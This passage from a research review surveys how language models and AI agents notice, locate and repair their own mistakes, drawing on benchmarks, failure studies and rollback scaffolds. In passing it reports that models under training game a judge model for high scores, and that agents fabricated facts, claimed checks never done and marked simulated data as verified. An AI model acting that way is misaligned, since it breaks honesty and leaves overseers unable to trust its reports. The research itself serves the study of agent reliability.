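A value of 0% means that the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means that it never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. The average across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Commercial models also had the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the mistake was in its own reply.

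Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3%. The table shows their average accuracy on the three sets of questions.

| Questions | Mistake in own reply | Same, followed by "Wait" | Mistake in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| Word problems with a planted mistake | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder maths with real model mistakes | 20% | 50% | 62% |

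Tsui concludes that the models can already correct themselves but do not activate this ability, and attributes this to their training data. In four widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though over 98% of those examples came from outside mathematics, which is modest evidence that self-correction can carry over between subjects.

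Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when the mistake was their own and when it came from the user, and found a consistent difference. Pushing a model's activity towards the pattern for a user's mistake made it correct more of its own mistakes. On word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 2% to 26% at one setting, still well short of the 65% it reached when the mistake came from the user. "Wait" hardly moved the models' activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

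These results show that the models could have solved many of the problems they left wrong, but they are less convincing evidence that the models can detect mistakes. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model can solve the problem afresh in a new reply without finding the faulty step. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of starting a new turn. Every item also contains a mistake, so a model that doubted everything would do well. Adding "Wait" to right answers could do the kind of damage that Huang and colleagues saw.

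The model might also never have made the planted mistakes itself. Tsui therefore took mistakes that three small models had made and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models then got the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Tsui treats these rates as a minimum, since a model may still fail to use relevant knowledge that it has. But some of the successes could be luck, because a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes works even if the model hasn't noticed a mistake. For most of the mistakes that these models actually make, there is no evidence of a hidden ability to correct them.

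Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off, averaged 84% accuracy after a planted mistake with reasoning on and 12% with it off. Reasoning training evidently teaches models to revise what they have written when it contains a mistake they can recognise.

### Whether reflection changes the answer

Tests with planted mistakes show what a reasoning model can do, but not how often it corrects itself in ordinary use. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, from small ones to a full-sized version of DeepSeek-R1. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

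Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model finds the correct answer, 49, and then repeatedly confirms it.

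Kang and colleagues then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning to see what it had improved. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Training models on examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting themselves either. When a model's current answer was wrong, its next one was right about 5% of the time, regardless of how many such examples it had been trained on.

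The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. So about 19% of its first answers were wrong, and further reflection would have corrected about a fifth of them, after subtracting any right answers it made wrong. This estimate is rough because a small separate model had to identify the first answer. A catch rate of 0.2 would still be far too low to make very long tasks feasible.

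Their method also misses any correction before the first answer. If a model makes an algebra mistake, notices it three lines later and gets the right result, the method counts the solution as right on the first try. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better self-correction during the reasoning. That would fit Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover well from mistakes planted partway through.

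d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the working. They trained small models with DeepSeek's method and collected more than a million solutions to maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Another language model judged whether each solution contained a real change of strategy, announced by a word such as "wait". Only about 6% did, and the share did not grow with training.

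Solutions with a change of strategy were also less likely to be right. For the smallest model, accuracy on maths problems was 14% with a change and 33% without. Part of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems, but about 8 points remained when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

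The method may also miss many changes, since it counts only those the model announces. The results for larger models are unclear. According to the paper's text, DeepSeek-R1 changed strategy in at most 0.25% of solutions, but one of the paper's tables shows about 5%.

In one experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the smallest model to reconsider every answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy on maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model fixed about 23% of its wrong answers but also changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because it had started with many more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose about 14 points. The gains were larger where the model had been least certain of its words, so it would make sense to ask it to reconsider only in those cases.

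All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them very small, so the percentages are poor estimates for the strongest systems of 2026.

### From maths problems to agents

Success on maths problems shows that training can produce self-correction without anyone labelling the mistakes. But the training depends on an automatic check of the final result, such as comparing a maths answer with a key or running a program against tests. DeepSeek chose not to use a second model as the judge for reasoning problems, because the model being trained tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. Developers cannot directly apply the same method where no reliable check exists.

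Errors in maths problems are also unusually easy to undo. A model can cross out a wrong line of algebra at any time before it gives its answer. In the model of runs that go off track and return, the chance of irreversible failure is zero until the end. A model can also write many separate solutions and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that, when both methods used nine solutions per problem, this kind of voting reached 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% for a system in which copies of the model debated one another. An agent can't repeat a payment nine times in the same way, because each payment would take effect.

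In other respects, correcting errors is easier for an agent because error messages and test results give it outside information. Kumar and colleagues describe correction without such information as substantially harder. Tsui suggests passing one agent's work to another, so that the second agent is checking for another agent's mistakes rather than its own.

But outside information is sometimes misleading. The agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line received a message reporting success, and rereading it would not have revealed the mistake. The agent would have had to look up which line had changed. In a maths problem, by contrast, everything the model needs to find its mistake is already on the page.

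## Whether agents notice that a step has failed

The agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line had no sign of its error, but other agents miss errors even when they have the evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples from chemistry tasks in which an agent has to work out a compound's structure. In one run, the agent retrieves a list of 20 candidate molecules that includes the right one, but guesses without consulting the list. In another, the agent's proposed structure should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal comes from three. The agent notes the discrepancy but keeps the structure as its final answer.

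An agent can therefore miss an error because it has no evidence of one, because its written reasoning never mentions the evidence in its context window, or because it explains the evidence away. Each case needs a different improvement. An agent with no evidence has to look for some, though in some settings there is none to find. An agent that explains evidence away has to get better at giving up a belief, and more checking might only give it more evidence to explain away.

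### How often agents notice

Of the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 1,851 were tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the agents ran on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first two people's agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. The biology labels were not fully independent of AI, because the annotation screen showed a model's suggestions, which annotators were told to verify.

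People identified the mistakes. Two Gemini language models then read the agent's reasoning after each first mistake and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong. The first four rows of the table are shares of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, and the last two are shares of failed runs.

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The run never solves the task | 69.5% | Human labels and the task's own scoring |
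| The agent never acknowledges the mistake | 38.5% | Model judges |
| The agent keeps going without correcting it | 72.6% | Model judges |
| All three happen in one run | 13.7% | Model judges |
| A failed run has no single turning point | about 43% | Human labels |
| A failed run ends on a step that looks correct | 84.1% | Human labels |

The 38.5% figure overstates how well agents notice their mistakes. They usually acknowledged a mistake because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly wrong, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Nearly half of the first mistakes (46%) were reasoning or planning errors, and a bad plan doesn't produce an error message when the agent adopts it. The one-in-seven figure doesn't separate agents that had no sign of a mistake from agents that overlooked one.

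The model judges could only count what an agent wrote down. Rahman and colleagues therefore regard their measure of unnoticed mistakes as a lower bound. But it could also be too high, because an agent that noticed a mistake and changed course without saying so would count as not having noticed. They describe their findings on noticing and recovery as directional because the samples were smaller than those for their other results.

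The 84.1% figure also needs care because annotators labelled the agent's reasoning and actions but not what the environment returned. A run can therefore end on a "correct" step even when a failed test is on the screen. The figure also includes runs with no turning point, which have no step marked wrong and so end on a correct step by definition. Without them, the share falls to roughly 72%. Most failed runs still end on a reasonable-looking step, but they may have shown earlier signs of trouble.

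### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues come closest to counting the three cases. For each of their 95 failed runs, the annotator recorded whether anything before the visible failure contradicted the error and, if so, how the agents responded.

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| There was none | 27 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
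| An agent acted on it, but the run still failed | 7 |

In the one remaining run, presumably no agent ever saw the evidence. By this count, fewer than three in ten failures are due to a lack of evidence and more than four in ten to unread evidence. In 32 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, that evidence was already available when the error occurred. Some of the 19 runs in the third row are not strictly cases of explaining away, because the agents gave no reason for carrying on. In one, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

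This is compatible with the finding that agents rely on error messages, because contrary evidence often comes in another form, such as a web page that doesn't support what the plan assumed. About a quarter of the original errors were fabrications. In these, an agent made up a fact, claimed a check it had never done, or passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real value, and some of those tools then reported success.

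An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the error or the agent coordinating the work flagged it in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 other runs, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", and no other agent followed up.

These counts aren't reliable as rates for agents in general, because all 95 runs failed and the sample leaves out any run that succeeded because an agent used the evidence. Suppose 1,000 runs contain evidence against an error, and agents act on it and succeed in 900 of them but ignore it and fail in the other 100. A study of only the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, although they used it in 90% of runs. The finding that nobody acted on the evidence in 88% of cases therefore describes failed runs and can't be used to estimate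 how often agents miss errors.

The annotator was also an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and a separate instance read each run. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often people would agree with it. In 88 runs, they could compare its choice of the original error with a human label of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. This comparison tests where Claude located the error, but not its judgement that some earlier observation contradicted the error. That judgement is easier to make once you know that the run failed.

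The systems are also old. The runs come from two public collections released with 2025 papers, and nearly all involve teams of agents answering questions. In 55% of the annotated runs from one system, Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Some of these agents may therefore have lost the chance to act on what they had seen.

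*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a more controlled experiment, suggests how an agent can receive evidence without using it. It examines 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. The researchers probed the agent's belief about a relevant fact and found that it had no strong view before acting. After acting, but before seeing the result, it held a strong and wrong belief about what had happened, and the result moved that belief only slightly towards the truth. The agent then chose its next action based on what it had expected to see. Because the study selected only cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, it cannot show how often this happens.

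Wang and colleagues also had their annotator judge which safeguards could have caught each error. The annotator thought a separate judge, reading the evidence that the working agent had not used, could have caught the error in 74% of runs, the highest share for any safeguard. The share for checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them was 43%. These figures are opinions about finished runs, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and they assume that a model acting as judge would recognise the evidence when it read it.

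### Whether a model can find the mistake when asked

Rahman and colleagues tested that ability directly. They chose 1,423 runs, about 44,000 steps, from their collection and released them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They gave each of six leading models a task, the complete numbered record of an agent's attempt, and a definition of an error. The model had to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right step in runs that had failed.

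| Judge | Software | Terminal | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |

No judge reached a third in software or terminal work. The judges did much better in biology, but that part has only 38 failed runs, and half of those are shorter than ten steps. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges made larger errors on the longest runs within each field, which is a discouraging sign for very long tasks.

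The judges got these scores even though the record contained the evidence they needed to spot the mistakes. The study counts a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and the judges had that information as well as everything that happened afterwards. They either overlooked the evidence or failed to see what it implied.

Naming the exact step is a strict test, though. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the right one in about half of the software and terminal runs, and the human annotators did not always agree on the step. A judge also scores zero for location on any failed run it wrongly passes. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed software runs, which is much of the reason it named the right step in only 7.2% of them. When it did flag a run, it named the right step about 23% of the time.

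Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising a failed run is far easier than locating the mistake in it. But on their figures, the best judges in the two larger fields, software and terminal work, were barely better at recognising failure than a judge that flagged every run. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of failed runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best judge scored 69.9% in software and 88.2% in terminal work. Flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs failed. In biology, the best judge reached 80%, compared with about 54% for flagging every run.

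The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. The published rates imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs and about 55% of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and about 17%. An agent that tried to fix something whenever GPT-5.5 flagged a problem would spend much of its time repairing work that was already right, and might spoil it, as happened when models reviewed their own maths answers.

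### A missing ability or an untrained one

Rahman and colleagues argue that large models cannot locate mistakes because nobody has trained them to, citing a small model they call Scout as evidence. If they are right, developers might remove this bottleneck fairly quickly, but it could last for some time if the task is beyond the models' abilities.

Scout started as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the largest Qwen model among the judges. Its training used 1,904 labelled runs from software and terminal work. Gemini 3 Flash first wrote an explanation of why each step was right or wrong, with the human labels to guide it, and Scout learned to imitate those explanations. It then practised on its own, using the same group-based reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1. For a failed run, the reward was

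$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it labelled wrong, and $v$ is 1 if its verdict on the whole run was right and 0 otherwise. The product matters because most steps are correct. If the reward had used the average of $R_c$ and $R_i$, Scout could have earned half marks by approving every step. With the product, approving everything earns nothing, and so does rejecting everything.

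Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges and could still locate them in biology, which was absent from its training. They also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On 500 software tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Flash's 77.4%, a difference of three tasks.

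Scout may have done better at localisation because it learned where these annotators tend to place the first mistake, while the other judges had to infer this from a short definition. That would fit with how often the other judges chose a step close to the labelled one. The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain this way, because the tasks' own tests determine success there. Training still probably explains a good part of the difference, at least for errors that somebody has labelled in similar work.

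Scout reads another agent's run after it has finished, whereas an agent has to notice its own mistake while there is still time to fix it. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with ReflecTool-Bench, a benchmark of 968 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, with errors planted on both the user's side and the assistant's. In one test, a model diagnoses errors in someone else's conversation, and in the other it has to detect and repair its own earlier mistakes. Performance across 12 models was much worse on the second test. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's.

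This resembles the blind spot Tsui found in maths, but it occurs in work with tools. It suggests that an agent may know enough to recognise an error and still not apply that knowledge to its own record. As in Tsui's experiment, using planted errors is a weakness, because the model might not have made some of them itself.

Asking models directly whether something has gone wrong can bring out some of their unused ability to detect errors. *BenchTrace* (2026) shows models snapshots of agents at work in six environments and tests in turn whether they can detect, locate and diagnose errors. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B gave the wrong answer on detection for only 6% of snapshots, but both passed all three tests on fewer than 30%. Being asked alerts the model that something may be wrong, whereas an agent in the middle of a job would have to suspect this unprompted. Detection was hardest in the easier tasks,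 such as planning a group trip, because the errors there were more subtle.

Several groups have tried to train agents to have this suspicion, which is simplest when the error is visible. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes training models to explain why a tool call failed and write a corrected one, which improved their recovery from such errors. The method starts with a call that is known to have failed, so it is more relevant to diagnosing and repairing errors than to noticing them.

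*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) targets errors that produce no message. Without extra training, the small model Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its runs and later recovered from 19% of its wrong steps, as judged by an OpenAI model. To build training examples, Li and Cai looked for places where attempts at the same task diverged and one turned out worse, and for loops in which an agent repeated an action and got the same result. A stronger model wrote a hint based on what happened there. The software restored the environment to that point, and the agent continued with the hint in view. Li and Cai then deleted the hint from the training text, so the model had to learn to make the correction without it.

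In one example, a user wants a budget limit worth 20,000 yuan. The agent converts the sum into dollars and sets the limit in the same step, but enters 20,000 instead of 2,857.14. The tool confirms the limit and reports no error. The agent then notices that it entered the amount in the wrong currency and corrects it. To catch the mistake, it only had to compare the number it entered with the output of the conversion, and it already had both.

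The training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final outcome, had reduced errors but left the recovery rate largely unchanged. Li and Cai's method improved recovery from individual wrong steps by a further 2.5 percentage points. So agents can learn to catch more of their own errors, but rewarding only the final outcome may not teach them to. The gain was small, however, and the study tested only two small models. An agent that recovers from about a fifth of its wrong steps also falls far short of the catch rates that long tasks require.

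Better noticing may also help less than expected. When Rahman and colleagues compared runs within the same field, agents that noticed their first mistake solved the task about as often as agents that didn't. In software, both groups succeeded 76% of the time. In terminal work, the rate was 18% for agents that noticed and 16% for those that didn't. Noticing could still help more than these figures suggest, because agents may notice the more serious mistakes, which are harder to fix, and agents that corrected a mistake without comment would count as not having noticed it. Even so, more than four in five of the terminal agents that noticed their first mistake still failed.

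## Finding the cause and trying something different

An agent that has noticed an error still has to work out the cause and try something different. Early agents often repeated the same action. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers sorted two sets of failed runs by the main reason for failure. One set came from a late 2023 version of GPT-4, and the other from o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later.

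| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

From GPT-4 to o1, repetition went from the most common reason for failure to one of the rarest, while giving up too early doubled. The table covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often either model repeated itself overall. METR notes that o1 also solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. On those, o1 may have stopped where GPT-4 would have kept repeating itself, and neither agent found something that worked.

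### How many errors agents repair

ReInBench, the dataset that includes the flight search, gives a newer and larger comparison. Duan and colleagues published it in October 2026. Two language models proposed labels for each run, and three researchers, who could see the models' answers, then checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors in the 1,259 runs, or 52%.

Three of the agents worked on desktop software such as spreadsheets, and a fourth, based on GPT-5, worked on websites. The rates per run below are calculated from the paper's counts.

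| Agent's model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (websites) | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

These counts show whether agents are making fewer errors or catching more of them, which time horizons cannot show. Anthropic released the two Claude models seven months apart in 2025. The later model made 48% fewer errors per run, and the share of errors left unrepaired fell by 37%, from 54% to 34%. Together, these changes cut unrepaired errors per run by about two-thirds, and making fewer errors contributed somewhat more than better recovery. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer errors overall.

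The per-run figures are approximate because Duan and colleagues dropped runs with incomplete or inconsistent labels, and dropped more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 of 360) than for the other two desktop agents. The difference in repair rates is better supported. On tasks where all three agents made at least one error, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Easier tasks alone therefore don't explain the newer Claude model's higher repair rate, although its errors may have been easier to fix.

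When agents repaired an error, they usually did so quickly. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on websites, and the agent typically recognised the error after about one step. The slowest repair took 78 steps. The newer Claude model repaired more errors but did not repair them faster, since all three desktop agents had a median of two steps on the tasks they shared.

This pattern suggests that some errors are much easier to repair than others. The desktop agents never repaired 45% of their errors. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, and half of the repairs came within two steps, an agent would repair almost all of its errors within 20 steps. Some runs may have ended too soon, and some errors may have quickly become harder to fix, but the agent seems to have been unable to fix others from the start. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict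 whether an agent would recover, using only the task and up to five steps ending with the error. Its predictions were right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting recovery.

### Whether repairs save the task

In ReInBench, 727 runs contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

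Fixing only some errors may not help, because one remaining error can ruin a task. If an agent enters the right airport and fixes the date but leaves the wrong number of passengers, it still books the wrong trip.

The comparison could also miss a benefit, because an agent can only repair *some* of its errors if it made at least two. Suppose each unrepaired error cuts the chance of finishing to a fifth. A run with one such error then succeeds 20% of the time, and a run with two succeeds 4% of the time. Repairing one of the two raises the chance from 4% to 20%, but that is still no better than a run in which the agent made a single error and never repaired it.

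The higher success rate after full repair doesn't prove that the repairs caused it. An agent is more likely both to repair its errors and to finish when the task is easier or the model is stronger, so some of the gap between 60% and 20% would appear even if repairs made no difference. To measure the effect of repairs, researchers would have to start from the same error many times and change only whether the agent could repair it.

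Agents also failed in 40% of the runs where they had repaired every labelled error. The labels may have missed some errors, but some of these agents probably lacked the ability to do the task, so better recovery would not have helped them.

### Why a second attempt often fails

A second attempt can fail because the agent still holds the belief that caused the first failure, as with the agent that typed "SEA" into the address bar a second time.

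Rahman and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. They had language models classify 6,967 mistakes from failed software and terminal runs and judge whether each was fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only about a third of them were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. So when an agent corrects a rejected command, it is often fixing the result of an earlier mistake, and the belief behind the command can lead to another bad one. The share of mistakes that were fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. These shares are rough, because two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

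The step labels, which don't depend on a model's judgement, show that mistakes come in clusters.

| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

If these chances depend only on the previous step, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in terminal work, so agents usually return to sensible steps quite soon. But a sensible step does not undo the damage from an earlier wrong one. For example, an agent can delete the wrong file and then write twenty lines of good code that depend on it. These figures therefore can't be used as the rates at which agents leave and return to the track in the two-state model.

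Rahman and colleagues interpret the clustering as errors spreading from one step to the next, but differences between runs could also produce it. Suppose 7% of runs are so hard that the agent gets half of its steps wrong, and in the rest it gets one step in 100 wrong. Even if no mistake ever caused another, a step would be wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one, almost exactly the software figures. Both effects are probably present in real runs, but the step labels alone cannot show how much one mistake contributes to the next.

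### When past mistakes lead to new ones

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the mistakes in a model's record while keeping the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

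All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

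When the record contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect on turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and larger size did not prevent the drop. Only the record had changed, so the earlier mistakes must have made new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next words, since a string of wrong answers is most likely to be followed by another wrong answer.

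They tried three remedies:

- **Reasoning before answering.** The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and in their new reasoning they did not refer back to their old answers.
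- **A shorter record.** Models without reasoning did better when they could see only the most recent turns. This works in the running-total task because the latest total is all the model needs from its past. In longer work it can be risky. The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" would have had even less chance of working out why no reply came if it had lost the record of doing so.
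- **Rechecking on every turn.** Asking Gemma 3 models to verify their previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The first result matters most for current agents, since the strongest ones now use reasoning models. These agents may be much less prone to copying their own mistakes than the 2025 models that answered directly. But adding up numbers is much simpler than what most agents do, and a model can do it without relying on its old answers, whereas an agent repairing software has to build on its earlier work, including any mistakes in it.

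Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in published descriptions of failed agent runs. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures resembled it in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are loose because they count cases in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent that still held the same wrong belief would also repeat them.

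### Going back to an earlier point

An error can survive in the agent's beliefs, in its record and in the files it has changed. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe an addition to the scaffold that addresses all of these together:

1. Before each call to the model, the software saves a checkpoint $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its working files.
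2. The agent submits its work. If an automatic checker rejects it, the agent learns which requirement it failed first and decides whether to continue from where it is or go back.
3. To go back, the agent requests a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. It picks one and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The software restores both the files and the context to the chosen checkpoint $d_k$. It removes everything that came later, but adds the new note and any earlier ones to the context.
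5. The agent continues from there.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library that reads astronomical images, then use it to catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

Without AgentRewind, the agent made new broken files. The library correctly rejected them, but they were not the originals, and the run ended with nine of the ten requirements met. A version that started again after each rejection got the original files back every time but lost its repairs to the library. It restarted 26 times and never met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repaired library, used the right setting, and met all ten requirements.

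Zhuang and colleagues compared these approaches on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering jobs with five to twelve linked requirements each. A run ended if the first requirement the agent failed was the same on five submissions in a row. The table gives the average success rate over three rounds of testing.

| After a rejection, the agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
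| continues, and a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| starts again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| can go back to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over the best alternative was modest on the jobs with the shortest runs and much larger on the others, as one would expect if recovery matters more in longer tasks. Going back also helped GPT-5.4 in two other scaffolds, raising its success rate by 16 percentage points in one and 23 in the other.

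MettleBench favours this method because many of its jobs include operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another group built, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more tasks out of 89. Starting again had a success rate of 70.8% there, lower than simply continuing.

The most convincing test started with 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck. Zhuang and colleagues made two identical copies of each run, including the context and the files, and told both agents that the previous approach had failed and to try something different. Agents that could only continue from that point solved 8% of the tasks, while those that could also go back solved 30%, leaving 35 of the 50 unsolved. Each pair began in the same state, so easier tasks can't explain the difference, as they might in ReInBench.

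Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. When the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9%, close to the 62.2% it achieved with no way of going back. The record of the failed attempt may have led the agent to repeat its mistakes, or confused it by describing files that had since been restored. Without the notes, success fell to 51.2%, because the agent could forget why its last attempt had failed. Restoring the context without the files gave 43.9%. These last two versions did worse than the agent with no way of going back, so a scaffold that provides only part of the recovery method can be worse than none.

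These gains depend on an automatic checker that tells the agent its work is wrong and describes the first problem, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the agent would have noticed by itself. They also depend on working files that can be restored. AgentRewind cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service, so it would not help an agent that had sent a message to the wrong person.

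Where both conditions hold, recovery can improve without a new model. Zhuang and colleagues needed only 150 to 300 lines of code to connect their system to each scaffold. This partly supports the premise that recovery is improving, but it also means progress could be much faster in software, where checkers and backups are common, than in work that has neither.

### How often people still step in

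When an agent makes an error in everyday use, a person often fixes it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. OpenAI's staff were asking colleagues for less help with troubleshooting, apparently because agents were doing more of the debugging.

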